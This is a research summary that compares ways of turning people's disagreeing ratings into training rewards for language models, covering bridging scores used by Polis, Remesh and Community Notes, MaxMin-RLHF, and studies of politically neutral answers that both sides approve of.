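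To compare ways of handling disagreement, the team trained models on five versions of the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each version lowered toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with the same models before training.

| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating, kept separate | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each answer | −0.229 |
| The most common rating (majority vote) | −0.158 |
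| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues report that preserving disagreement reduces toxicity 53% more than majority voting does, and they conclude that disagreement is information rather than noise. Part of the gap may come from the amount of data. Keeping every rating gives about three times as many ratings to train on as keeping one per answer, and if 85% of answers drew some disagreement, training only on full agreement left about 260 answers.

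The rating scale might explain why averaging did so much better than majority voting. The amount of data doesn't, since both methods leave one rating per answer. An average reflects every rater's choice to some degree. But when three people choose among five options, they may well all choose differently, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Majority voting would then often amount to picking one rater, which fits the nearly equal results for those two methods.

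The winning method also pools the ratings, since the team put them all into one training set with no record of who made each one. The experiment is good evidence against holding a vote on each answer before training. It provides little evidence on whether one pooled model serves different groups fairly, because the team measured a single toxicity score and not each group's approval.

### When pooling works well

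Pooling has advantages. The developer needs only one reward model, doesn't have to decide how to divide raters into groups, and doesn't have to ask them about their politics, ethnicity or disabilities, which some would rather not reveal.

Pooling also makes better use of scarce data. Suppose the town can collect 1,000 comparisons, 100 for each of the ten possible pairs of answers. The typical sampling error in the pooled share for each pair is then about five percentage points. Only about ten of the 100 comparisons would come from disabled residents, and the error in their share would be about 16 points. A developer who wants to maximize the worst-off group's reward, for example, would rely on the noisier figure.

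Random rating errors do little harm to a pooled score. If raters click on the wrong answer in a tenth of comparisons, Compromise's win rate falls from 70% to 66% and For's from 55% to 54%, while the lowest rates rise slightly and the order stays the same. More generally, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the reward model ranks answers by their average value if people's departures from each answer's average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Many differences in taste probably come close to meeting this condition. For example, people may differ slightly on how long a recipe should be, without minding much.

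The condition fails when one answer divides people much more than another, as For does in the town. It also fails when errors tend in the same direction, as they did in PluriHarms, where the less consistent raters were also more lenient. When the facts are disputed, as with shop sales, pooling many independent guesses may well be more accurate than relying on a single guess, but if most raters make the same mistake, the reward model will learn it. When a request is ambiguous, the pooled score tends to favor the more common reading, which is usually tolerable because the user can ask again.

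Conflicts of values or interests fit the condition worst, because people's preferences then differ greatly from the average in ways tied to particular answers. Adding raters wouldn't average out the disabled residents' dislike of Compromise, because it isn't noise. If the town surveyed 10,000 people in the same proportions, it would get the same win rates, and Compromise would still win.

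## How is approval across groups measured and trained for?

Computing a cross-group score requires a partition of people into groups, a record of who approved of what, and a formula that combines the groups' approval rates into one number. The best-known formulas come from platforms that rank people's comments, and developers can adapt them to score a language model's answers.

### Multiplying approval rates or taking the lowest

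On Polis, participants submit short comments about a policy question and vote on other people's comments. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes how Polis then works out the groups from the votes. It arranges the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each comment. Most people vote on only some of the comments, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that comment. It then uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which the votes vary most, and draws a map from them on which people who voted alike are close together. A clustering algorithm divides the map into groups. Blair and colleagues' version uses between two and five groups, choosing the number that separates people most cleanly.

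Polis scores a comment by multiplying its approval rates in all the groups:

Polis score = a₁ × a₂ × … × aₖ

where a₁ is the approval rate in the first group, and so on. To avoid reading too much into a handful of votes, it adds one imaginary approval and one imaginary disapproval to each group. If only two people in a group have voted on a comment and both approve, the rate is therefore 75%, not 100%.

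Remesh usually starts from groups that the organizers name in advance, such as Israelis and Palestinians in a peacebuilding dialogue. Its score is the lowest approval rate in any group:

Remesh score = min(a₁, a₂, …, aₖ)

Both formulas give a low score to a comment that one group loves and another rejects. The table shows their scores for the town's five cycle-lane answers, counting only supporters and opponents.

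| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compromise | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| All Views | 65% | 65% | 0.42 | 0.65 |
| Access | 30% | 40% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| For | 95% | 10% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Against | 10% | 95% | 0.10 | 0.10 |

"Compromise" ranks first under both formulas, as it did under the pooled reward model. Most of the ten disabled residents don't approve of it, but their views don't affect the ranking here. "For" drops from second place to a tie with "Against" for last, and "Access" rises from last to third.

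### When the product and the minimum disagree

The two formulas agree about the town because the leading answers are equally popular in both camps. Blair and colleagues give a case where the formulas disagree. Of 100 people, 70 belong to one group and 30 to the other, and 60 of the 100 approve of a comment. The scores depend on how many of those 60 belong to each group.

| Where the 60 approvers are | Approval rates | Product | Minimum |
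|---|---|---|---|
| 42 in the large group, 18 in the small | 60% and 60% | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| 30 in the large group, 30 in the small | 43% and 100% | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 60 in the large group, none in the small | 86% and 0% | 0 | 0 |

The minimum is highest when the approval rates are equal, whereas the product is highest when the *numbers* of approvers are equal. This is because, for groups of fixed size, the product is proportional to the number of cross-group pairs of approvers. The 30–30 split has 30 × 30 = 900 such pairs, and the 42–18 split has 42 × 18 = 756. Blair and colleagues call the first principle proportionality and the second connectivity.

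If cross-group approval means that every group approves, the minimum captures it more faithfully than the product. In the 30–30 split, 40 of the 70 people in the large group don't approve of the comment, yet the product ranks it above one that most people in both groups approve of. But the minimum ignores any improvement outside the least favorable group. If approval stays at 60% in one group and rises from 60% to 100% in the other, the minimum doesn't change, while the product rises from 0.36 to 0.60.

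*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) scored comments from four Polis conversations, each with two opinion groups, and found that the minimum closely tracked the product, so the choice between them made little difference there. It also tested whether bridging comments win over both sides by being vague. Ambiguous comments did not score significantly higher in any of the four conversations.

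### Community Notes: viewpoints instead of groups

Community Notes, the system for adding context to tweets that began as Birdwatch, places each rater and each note on a continuous scale of viewpoints instead of sorting people into groups (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, *Birdwatch*, 2022). It infers these positions from past ratings, without asking anyone about politics. To do this, it uses matrix factorization, which approximates a large, mostly empty table of ratings using a few numbers for each rater and note.

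The model predicts how rater u will rate note n, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful, i_u is how lenient this rater is, f_u is the rater's viewpoint, and f_n is the note's viewpoint. If f_u and f_n have the same sign, as when a left-leaning rater sees a left-leaning note, their product is positive and the model predicts a better rating. The note's score is i_n, its helpfulness beyond what leniency and shared viewpoint explain.

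The fitting procedure chooses all these numbers together, by minimizing

(actual rating − predicted rating)², summed over all ratings, + 0.15 × (μ² + i_u² + i_n²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

The last two terms penalize large numbers, and these penalties produce most of the bridging. The penalty on helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint, so the model attributes a note's ratings to helpfulness only when viewpoint can't explain them with a smaller penalty.

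Suppose that μ is 0.3, that all raters are equally lenient (i_u = 0) and that each has a viewpoint of either +1 or −1. Ten raters at +1 all call Note A helpful. Five raters at +1 and five at −1 all call Note B helpful. For the model to predict a rating of about 1 for Note A, the note's helpfulness and viewpoint must together add 0.7 to μ. The penalty is smallest when the viewpoint is five times as large as the helpfulness, which leaves a helpfulness of just over 0.1. Note B's raters are split between the two viewpoints, so whatever the note's viewpoint adds to the predictions for one side, it takes away from the other. Nearly all of the 0.7 therefore has to come from helpfulness, which ends up above 0.6.

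In the published algorithm, a note appears under the tweet if its score is at least 0.40. A score of −0.08 or less marks it as unhelpful, and anything in between needs more ratings. Wojcik and colleagues set a strict standard because they thought it worse to show a bad note than to withhold a good one. Since the pilot began, the rating scale has gained a "somewhat helpful" option, which counts as 0.5 according to *Community Notes by X*.

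The system runs the calculation twice. After the first run, it drops raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time, along with people who wrote too many unhelpful notes. These filters removed about half of the raters and half of the ratings. They are meant to keep careless or malicious people from influencing the result, but they can also remove raters who sincerely and regularly disagree with the emerging consensus.

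A single scale of viewpoints also captures only one kind of disagreement. Wojcik and colleagues tried adding a second scale, but it barely improved the predictions. They had an average of only 18 ratings per note, so the small improvement may be due to limited data rather than to people's opinions being simple.

The team tested the algorithm in surveys of Twitter users. In December 2021, people who saw a note selected by matrix factorization were 41% less likely to agree with the misleading tweet than people who saw no note. For notes selected by the previous rule, which required 84% of raters to call a note helpful, the figure was 22%. Republicans' helpfulness ratings were about ten percentage points higher than with the baseline methods, and Democrats' were about three points higher. However, the team used this survey to choose among eight algorithms, and selecting the best performer tends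 to overstate its effect. In a new survey in April 2022, the effect of the chosen algorithm was 26%, but that survey included no notes from the old rule for comparison.

The April survey also shows that notes selected by a bridging score can get unequal approval. Nearly 80% of Democrats found the selected notes helpful, but only about half of Republicans did. The algorithm balances viewpoints among the volunteers who rate notes, and those volunteers may not resemble the public.

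### Averaging over many splits

Blair and colleagues object to the reliance of Polis and Remesh on a single partition, since people who agree about one thing often disagree about another. Their alternative lets every statement divide the participants. To score statement X, they take another statement Y and split people into those who approve of Y and those who don't. They measure X's approval rate on each side and combine the two rates with a formula such as the product or the minimum. They then do the same with every other statement and average the results:

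score of X = average over all Y of b(approval of X among those who approve of Y, approval of X among those who don't)

where b is the chosen formula. In their small example, six people vote on two statements. Persons 1, 2, 3 and 4 approve of X, and persons 1 and 5 approve of Y. Among the two people who approve of Y, one approves of X (50%), and among the other four, three do (75%). The minimum for X is therefore 0.50. Y has an approval rate of 25% among those who approve of X and 50% among the rest, so its minimum is 0.25. X bridges the division over Y better than Y bridges the division over X.

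They prove that any bridging score meeting three conditions must be an average of this kind. Two are hard to dispute: it shouldn't matter who cast which vote, and duplicating every voter shouldn't change the score. The third, additivity, is the most restrictive. It requires the score on two pooled sets of statements to be the average of their separate scores, weighted by the number of statements in each set.

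Additivity gives more weight to subjects with more comments. If fifty comments in a conversation concern parking fees and two concern wheelchair access, the division over fees counts about 25 times as much as the division over access. Blair and colleagues reply that this weighting is roughly right because contentious subjects attract more comments, and that moderators remove irrelevant comments. They also suggest giving empty or off-topic comments less weight. But the number of comments on a subject also depends on how many people it affects and how much time they have to write.

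Using many splits creates another difficulty, because the sizes of the groups now vary from one split to the next. Suppose that a statement has 30 approvers on each side. If the sides have 70 and 30 people, the product is 0.43, and if they have 50 each, it is 0.36. The approvers are the same in both cases, and only the people who *don't* approve have moved. Blair and colleagues see no decisive reason to prefer either arrangement, so they propose a formula that treats them alike:

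pairwise disagreement = 4 × (w × a₁) × ((1 − w) × a₂)

where w is the share of people on the first side. This gives 0.36 for both arrangements. For any fixed w, it ranks statements in the same order as the Polis product.

The name comes from a simpler description of the same score. For every pair of people who approve of X, we can compute the fraction of all statements on which their votes differ. Averaging the formula over all splits gives a number proportional to the sum of these fractions. A statement scores high if many people approve of it and those people disagree about much else, which is close to what people mean by bridging.

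### From overall approval to the minimum

For those who prefer equal rates to equal numbers, Blair and colleagues propose a family of formulas called p-means:

p-mean = (w × a₁^p + (1 − w) × a₂^p)^(1/p)

The number p sets how much a low approval rate on one side lowers the score. At p = 1, the formula gives the overall approval rate, so which side the approvers are on makes no difference. As p falls, the lower rate counts for more, and the score approaches that rate as p approaches minus infinity. At p = 0, where the formula would divide by zero, its limit is a weighted geometric mean.

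In the example with groups of 70 and 30 people, the split with 60% approval in both groups scores 0.60 at every value of p. The 30–30 split scores 0.60 at p = 1, 0.55 at p = 0, 0.52 at p = −1 and 0.43 at the minimum. In the example of the town's supporters and opponents, For scores 0.62 at p = 1 and 0.22 at p = −1, while All Views scores 0.65 at both.

A developer who uses a p-mean therefore has to choose how far approval from one group can make up for a lack of approval from another. Neither the label "bridging" nor Blair and colleagues' three conditions determine that choice.

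### Tests on French elections

Blair and colleagues compared the scores using surveys from the French presidential elections of 2002 and 2007, in which voters could approve of as many candidates as they liked. The 2002 data cover 2,597 voters and 16 candidates, and the 2007 data cover 2,836 voters and 12 candidates. Both datasets include every voter's vote on every candidate. They computed the Polis score, pairwise disagreement and the p-mean at its minimum setting, averaging the last two over the splits that the candidates induced.

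In 2002, pairwise disagreement ranked Lionel Jospin first, with 40% approval, while the Polis score and the minimum ranked Jean-Pierre Chevènement first. Chevènement had only 30% approval, but his approvers differed more from each other, so either choice is defensible.

The 2007 result is harder to defend. François Bayrou, a centrist with 47% approval, came first under both of the new scores but 11th of 12 under the Polis score. The Polis score put Arlette Laguiller first, although Bayrou had more approvers in these data and they were more diverse. Votes on Bayrou may have helped define the groups, because the clustering is based on variation in votes, and with nearly half of the voters approving of him, votes on him varied about as much as possible. If one of the resulting groups consisted largely of people who didn't approve of him, multiplying by its approval rate would greatly lower his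 score.

Polis itself might have ranked Bayrou differently, because it updates its groups as votes arrive, whereas Blair and colleagues grouped all the voters at once. On a real Polis conversation with 371 comments, their program reproduced the official scores exactly when it used Polis's own groups. With their own clustering, the ranking was still similar, but one comment's score changed by 0.565 on a scale from 0 to 1. The Bayrou result is therefore good evidence that a small change in the grouping can transform a score, but weak evidence about what Polis would have done. Such changes don't always occur, and on three smaller datasets, from a poster competition and a university's choice of tutorials, the rankings largely agreed.

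The team also tested what happens to the rankings when most votes are missing. In a typical Polis dataset in the public library they used, only 15.5% of the possible votes exist. They hid some of the French votes, recomputed each ranking and compared it with the ranking from the full data. When they hid votes at random, the pairwise disagreement and p-mean rankings stayed close to their full-data versions, but the Polis ranking deteriorated noticeably once fewer than half of the votes remained. When they imitated the way Polis chooses which comments to show people, the Polis ranking at low voting rates was negatively correlated with its full-data version.

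This test measures how stable a score is, not whether it finds the right statements. A plain approval rate would probably do well on it too. The gap was also smaller on the smaller datasets. Still, a score is of little use to a developer if its ranking partly reverses when people skip questions.

None of these scores distinguishes a population with two opposed blocs from one with many scattered opinions. Blair and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that their method compares only two statements at a time. The scores also rely on votes alone, so a disagreement about values and a misunderstanding of the question count equally if they produce the same votes.

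### From a score to a training reward

Platforms score comments that people have already voted on, but a language model in training writes thousands of new answers that have no votes. The developer therefore has to predict how each group would rate these answers, usually with a separate reward model for each group. The developer then combines each answer's scores with a formula, such as taking the minimum, and trains the language model on the result.

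The minimum and the product rank the answers in the same order, but they produce different models because training also uses the gaps between scores. Suppose the town's model initially writes each answer equally often and τ is 0.1. If the reward is the minimum, the optimal trained model writes Compromise about 2.7 times as often as All Views and 665 times as often as For. If the reward is the product, the figures are about 4 and 107.

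Prediction errors also affect the minimum more than they affect a pooled average, which spreads them across everyone. The minimum depends entirely on the group with the lowest estimate. If 75% of each of two groups approves of an answer, and each estimate has a typical error of ten percentage points, the lower estimate will average about 69%. Answers with uncertain reward-model estimates will therefore look worse than they are.

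### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) present an early method of this kind in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They first prove that, under their assumptions, a single reward model must serve some groups badly. The lower bound on a group's loss grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the raters shrinks.

Their method needs to know which comparisons came from the same person, but not what group that person belongs to. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. The program assigns each person to the reward model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups settle. Training then goes in rounds. In each round, the program finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the language model to raise that group's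 reward. The aim is to maximize

(lowest average reward of any group) − τ × (distance from the starting model)

MaxMin-RLHF applies the minimum to each group's *average* over many answers, which makes it slightly different from cross-group approval. Suppose the town's model could write only For, Against and Access. If it chose between For and Against by coin toss, average approval would be 52.5% among both supporters and opponents. That is higher than the 30% that Access guarantees, so MaxMin-RLHF would favor the coin toss. A reward that took the minimum separately for each answer would favor Access, because For and Against each have only 10% approval in one camp. A developer who wants every answer to be acceptable to both camps therefore has to use the second kind of reward.

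Chakraborty and colleagues first tested MaxMin-RLHF on GPT-2 with movie reviews. Of the simulated raters, 80% preferred positive reviews and 20% preferred short ones. Training with a single reward model produced reviews that were positive but long, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This shows that the method can recover a minority preference that the majority's would otherwise outweigh. But a review can easily be both positive and short, so the two groups' preferences did not really conflict.

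In a larger test, GPT-4 simulated the raters and the team trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model. A single reward model trained on data with ten majority users for every minority user predicted the majority's choices 72% of the time and the minority's 42% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. The table shows how often the trained models' answers beat those of the original Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4, for each of three pairs of groups. The first figure in each cell is for the group that was the majority in the 10:1 data.

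| Training method | First pair | Second pair | Third pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model, groups 10:1 | 55.1% / 45.1% | 54.0% / 46.0% | 56.0% / 45.0% |
| Single reward model, groups 1:1 | 56.0% / 52.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 55.9% / 52.6% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5% / 60.0% | 54.5% / 56.0% | 57.8% / 55.6% |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 percentage points in the minority group, with no apparent loss for the majority. But Chakraborty and colleagues say MaxMin-RLHF learned its groups from users who were evenly divided, so the 1:1 model is the fairer comparison. Against that model, MaxMin-RLHF's advantage in the same group shrinks to between two and eight points. With only 50 test prompts, a win rate has a typical sampling error of about seven points.

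MaxMin-RLHF is also resource-intensive because it needs a reward model for every group. *MPO* (2025) also describes practical limitations of the method and proposes a more efficient way to combine preferences by post-processing.

### Does rewarding the minimum help the worst-off group?

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) compared four ways of combining rewards from different groups. In federated training, each group keeps its data and sends only scores to a central server. The groups were countries in the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes Surveys, which supplied 2,554 multiple-choice questions. For each country, a small predictor estimated how people there would answer. The researchers then trained Gemma-2B-it, a small Google model, by rewarding it for matching these predictions.

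In one task, the model ranked the answer options from most to least popular. One reward gave more credit for getting the top positions right. With four options, getting first place right earned 0.4, second 0.3, third 0.2 and fourth 0.1. Since the countries disagreed, no single ranking could earn the full reward from all of them, and the server had to combine their rewards.

It combined the countries' rewards by taking their minimum, average or maximum, or by using an adaptive rule. The adaptive rule gives more weight to countries for which the model has performed poorly so far, and switches to a plain average once the rewards are nearly equal. The fairness index in the table is 1 when every country's reward is the same and falls as the rewards become more unequal.

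| Way of combining rewards | Fairness index | Average score | Worst country's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Average | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Maximum | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

Srewa and colleagues recommend the adaptive rule, which has the best fairness index and the best average. In their discussion, they also give its worst-group score as 0.61, but their results table shows that 0.61 is its average and that the worst country scored 0.45. The worst country's score was slightly higher under the plain average, at 0.47, and lowest under the minimum, at 0.44.

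Surprisingly, training on the minimum across countries didn't raise that minimum. The differences are small enough to be chance, and with other rewards, training on the minimum sometimes did come out ahead. Even so, a formula that defines success well may be a poor training signal. Under the minimum, only one country's opinion of each answer affects training, whereas the adaptive rule uses every country's opinion.

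The fairness index is limited too, because it measures equality, not satisfaction. If every country scored 0.1, the index would be a perfect 1. The survey may also have been an easy test, which Srewa and colleagues recognize in calling for trials on subjects where preferences conflict more sharply. Their reward measures how well the model predicts a country's opinions, not whether people there would approve of its answers. An opponent of the cycle lanes might agree that the model had described local opinion perfectly and still dislike its answer.

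## Can one answer win approval from both sides of a dispute?

Training a model to write answers that both sides approve of makes sense only if such answers exist. In the imaginary town, Compromise is one. It is less obvious that any answer could be acceptable to both sides on abortion or gun control, where people want opposite laws. The direct way to find out is to show people on both sides the same answers and ask whether they approve.

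### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Stray (2025) adapted Wikipedia's neutrality policy to create a standard that a developer could apply to any controversial question. Under that policy, the main participants in a dispute should be able to agree that an article presents their views accurately, even though they still disagree with each other. Stray rejected the idea that a neutral model should never change anyone's mind, because a model trained that way would have to hide good arguments and relevant facts. He also thought it was not enough for every statement to be true, since a writer can mislead people by choosing which truths to mention.

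Stray called his standard *maximum equal approval*. As many people as possible on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their view, and the share who say so should be the same on both sides. That share may be low. He thought the best possible answer to the question of whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win only 20% approval from each side.

Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, gave the standard a formal definition. For a question x and a possible answer y, let s₁(x, y) and s₂(x, y) be the two sides' approval. An answer is on the *Pareto frontier* if no other answer has higher approval on one side and at least as much on the other. The answer of maximum equal approval is then

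y* = the answer on the Pareto frontier with the smallest f(s₁, s₂)

where f measures how unequal the two sides' approval is. It could be the difference |s₁ − s₂|, the size of the log ratio |log(s₁/s₂)|, or the negative of the lower approval, −min(s₁, s₂).

If only the town's supporters and opponents count, For, Against and Compromise are on the frontier. Both camps approve of Compromise more than All Views or Access, so those two are not on it. Compromise has 75% approval in each camp, which makes it the answer of maximum equal approval.

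Stray and colleagues argue that, in theory, the choice of f doesn't matter. On a graph with one side's approval on each axis, each answer is a point and the diagonal marks equal approval. The frontier slopes downwards, because moving along it raises one side's approval and lowers the other's. If it is an unbroken curve from an answer the first side likes more to one the second side likes more, it must cross the diagonal. It can cross only once, because both sides prefer the higher of any two points on the diagonal, so the lower one isn't on the frontier. All three versions of f are smallest at the crossing. The difference and the log ratio are zero there, and any move along the frontier pushes one side's approval below the shared level. The answer of maximum equal approval is therefore also the one that ranks first by minimum score.

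An unbroken frontier is plausible, since a writer can alter an answer slightly in many ways. But to cross the diagonal, where both sides approve equally, the frontier must also contain answers that favor each side. Suppose one answer had 90% approval on one side and 95% on the other, and no other answer exceeded either figure. That answer would be the whole frontier and would lie off the diagonal, though most developers would probably accept it.

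In practice, a developer compares a handful of answers, and the versions of f can rank them differently. Suppose Answer P has 90% approval on one side and 60% on the other, while Answer Q has 59% and 61%. Both are on the frontier. The version that uses the difference ranks Q higher, although Q's approval is 31 points lower on one side and only one point higher on the other. The version that uses the minimum ranks P higher, which seems more sensible.

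### Testing the idea on American politics

*Politically Neutral AI* (Stray, 2025), a research plan, proposed training a model to write answers of maximum equal approval. The plan covered questions of both fact and value, and would have measured people's opinions before and after they read an answer. The narrower 2026 study tested answers from existing models, covered only policy questions that depend on values, and did not measure whether anyone changed their mind. The team released the results as a dataset called PARETO.

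The team picked 20 issues on which Americans are divided, including abortion, gun control, deportation and taxes on the wealthy. For each issue, they wrote one question that defined the sides, based on questions in established surveys. On abortion, one side thought it should be legal in all or most cases, and the other thought it should be illegal in all or most cases. The same person could take the more liberal side on abortion and the more conservative side on the death penalty. Most participants gave a mixture of liberal and conservative answers, so dividing them by party would have put many on the wrong side of some issues.

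Almost all the questions for the models came from Reddit, a discussion site, with light editing. Each issue had ten questions, ranging from strongly for the policy through neutral to strongly against it. One neutral question asks whether abortion should be legal. In a strongly charged one, the writer asks whether immigration officers can arrest a Spanish-speaking neighbor who slammed a door in the writer's face.

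Each of the 200 questions got eight answers of about 150 words, for a total of 1,600. Five of the eight were default answers, one each from versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama. GPT also wrote an answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it and a balanced one. For the balanced answer, GPT condensed the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and added an opening and a closing that took no side. The team alternated which side came first.

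The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each read four answers on different issues without knowing which model had written them. They rated their agreement with seven statements about each answer, which gave 208,152 ratings. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response". The team scored these ratings from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 1 for "strongly agree", in steps of 0.25, then averaged the scores on each side of the issue.

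| Answer | Conservative side's score | Liberal side's score | Issues where it was on the frontier | Issues where it had maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 | 17 | 12 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 13 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 7 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15 | 3 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 10 | 0 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1 | 0 |
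| Conservative (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 | 17 | 0 |
| Liberal (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 | 14 | 0 |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 on both sides. The best answers on school vouchers and on legal protection for hate speech reached 0.70 on both sides, while the best answers on abortion and healthcare scored lower. Balanced answers did best overall, with maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Changing f made almost no difference, and balanced answers won on the same share of issues under all three versions.

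Stray and colleagues report that the two sides' approval of balanced answers differed by less than 5% on average. The two sides' averages in the table differ by only 0.01, but gaps on individual issues can cancel out if they run in opposite directions. Grok's default answers also had an average gap of 0.01, although they favored liberals on some issues, such as abortion, and conservatives on others, such as deportation. They were on the frontier for only one issue because both sides gave them low scores.

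Each side approved of the balanced answers almost as much as answers arguing its own case. Conservatives' average approval was 0.68 for balanced answers and 0.74 for conservative ones, while liberals' was 0.69 for balanced answers and 0.75 for liberal ones. Both differences are less than 10%, so a balanced model might not drive away many partisan users. Approval fell much more on some issues, by 26% among conservatives on abortion and by 14% among liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Since the balanced answers always gave both sides equal space, Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to including the other side at all.

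### How much approval is that?

The scores measure average agreement rather than the share of people who approve, so they can sound higher than they are. A score of 0.60 is closer to "neither agree nor disagree" (0.50) than to "agree" (0.75). A group in which only 40% agreed with the statement would score 0.60 if everyone else were neutral. Stray and colleagues describe the best answers as having high approval on both sides, which is generous, because balanced answers mainly avoided offending people. When the team averaged each person's scores across all seven statements, balanced answers scored 0.25 or below in only 4% of readings, compared with 14% for one-sided answers. Balanced answers scored 0.75 or more in 42% of readings.

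The results are also more reliable for kinds of answer than for individual answers, because only about 19 people read each answer. Each kind of answer had about 90 readers on each side of each issue. If individual scores typically vary by 0.3 around the average, the average has a typical sampling error of about 0.03. Chance may therefore partly explain which answer came closest to equal approval on a particular issue, but it probably doesn't explain the general success of balanced answers.

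Liberals scored the default answers from every model except Grok higher than conservatives did. The gap was widest for GPT, at 0.12. Conservatives gave balanced answers almost the same score as liberals did, and the two sides gave similar scores to one-sided answers that favored their own view. The lean must therefore come mostly from what the default answers contain, not from a general dislike of AI-written text among conservatives. It also varies by issue. On school vouchers and hate speech, most of the default answers scored higher with conservatives.

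Answers to charged questions scored significantly lower than answers to neutral ones, and the drop was largest for default answers. A developer who tested a model only on neutral survey questions would therefore overestimate how much people who argue about politics would approve of its answers.

### Fairness and agreement

People can think an answer is fair without agreeing with its content. An opponent of the cycle lanes could say that All Views presents her case well, approve of it for that reason, and still oppose the lanes. Stray's 2025 proposal depends on this distinction, because people are meant to judge whether the answer fairly represents their view among others, not whether it is the answer they wanted.

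PARETO's main statement, "I approve of this AI response", doesn't separate agreeing with an answer from finding it fair to both sides. People gave the highest scores to one-sided answers that favored their own side. They would have marked those answers down if they had judged only fairness, so approval in the study partly reflects agreement.

The team also asked participants whether the answer was fair, included their view, was biased against that view and summarized the issue well. It then asked whether they trusted the AI and would use it again. Responses to all seven questions were positively correlated. Stray and colleagues conclude that the questions about the answers measure a single underlying attitude, which they call "ideologically-motivated approval".

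On average, balanced answers scored at most 2% lower for fairness than answers arguing the participant's own side. People barely marked an answer down for including their opponents' views, but they also found a one-sided argument for their own position, written as plain fact with the other side left out, about as fair as an answer that covered both sides. Asking people to rate fairness therefore doesn't remove the influence of agreement.

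The study shows that people who want opposite policies can accept the same text, but not that the text brings them closer together. Participants rated answers to someone else's question in a paid survey. Someone who had asked an angry question of their own might have less patience with a balanced answer, or might switch to a model that took their side. Participants' stated willingness to use the AI again rose with approval, but the study didn't track what they later used.

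Another model sorted the written comments by the reasons people gave, which offers some idea of what they disliked. Among people who strongly disliked a default answer, 49% complained that it was one-sided, and 43% that it oversimplified the issue. For balanced answers, which give each side a paragraph of the same length, both figures were 45%. Psychologists have often found a similar reaction to news coverage, which people with strong views see as biased against them even when it is even-handed. They call this the hostile media effect.

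Some people objected to balance itself. One participant wrote of school vouchers that "There are not two sides of this coin". Of the comments from people who strongly disliked a balanced answer, 10% mentioned false balance, compared with 6% for default answers. Only about 150 readers strongly disliked a balanced answer, so the 10% is about 15 people. Unclear writing was a more common complaint, at 20%. People who liked balanced answers praised their even-handedness and tone. They mentioned clarity less often than people who liked default answers did, and only 3% mentioned evidence.

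### When a dispute has more than two sides

Every issue in PARETO had two sides by design, but the definition allows for more with a suitable f. If the disabled residents in the town example count as a third side, all five answers are on the frontier, because switching from any one to another would lower approval in at least one group. If f is the gap between the highest and lowest approval rates, it is 55 points for Compromise and only five for All Views, so All Views now has maximum equal approval. All Views would also win if answers were ranked by their lowest approval rate.

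Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their two-sided design avoids the question of which sides count, and that an answer covering every position would be far too long. They suggest proportionally representative clustering, which divides n people into k sides and guarantees a place to any group of at least n/k people whose views are close enough. The advantage is that nobody has to decide whether a position is reasonable, only how many people hold it.

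The method offers little protection to very small groups, however much they stand to lose, because it considers only how many people hold a view. In a town of 100 people, a group needs 50 members to be sure of a place when there are two sides, and 34 when there are three. The ten disabled residents would be sure of a place only if the developer allowed for ten sides, which would be hard to fit into 150 words.

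Once a group is included, however, its size doesn't affect its influence on maximum equal approval, so the 35 opponents of the lanes count as much as the 55 supporters. Stray and colleagues see this as a protection for minorities, though they allow that some disputes may call for unequal weights, for example in proportion to each side's size.

### Tests that don't ask the two sides

The developers' own tests of political bias are cheaper, because a language model grades the answers and nobody has to survey opposing groups.

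Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that uses pairs of requests. One request might ask the model to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy, and the other to argue for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the model helps with both, with similar depth and strength of evidence. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, the even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

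A model could get a perfect score on this test without writing an answer that both sides approve of. Suppose one resident of the town asks for the case for cycle lanes and another asks for the case for parking. If the model replies with For and Against, equally well argued, it earns full marks, even though only 10% of the opposing camp approves of each answer. The test measures whether a model serves people on both sides equally well, which is closer to steerable pluralism than to cross-group approval.

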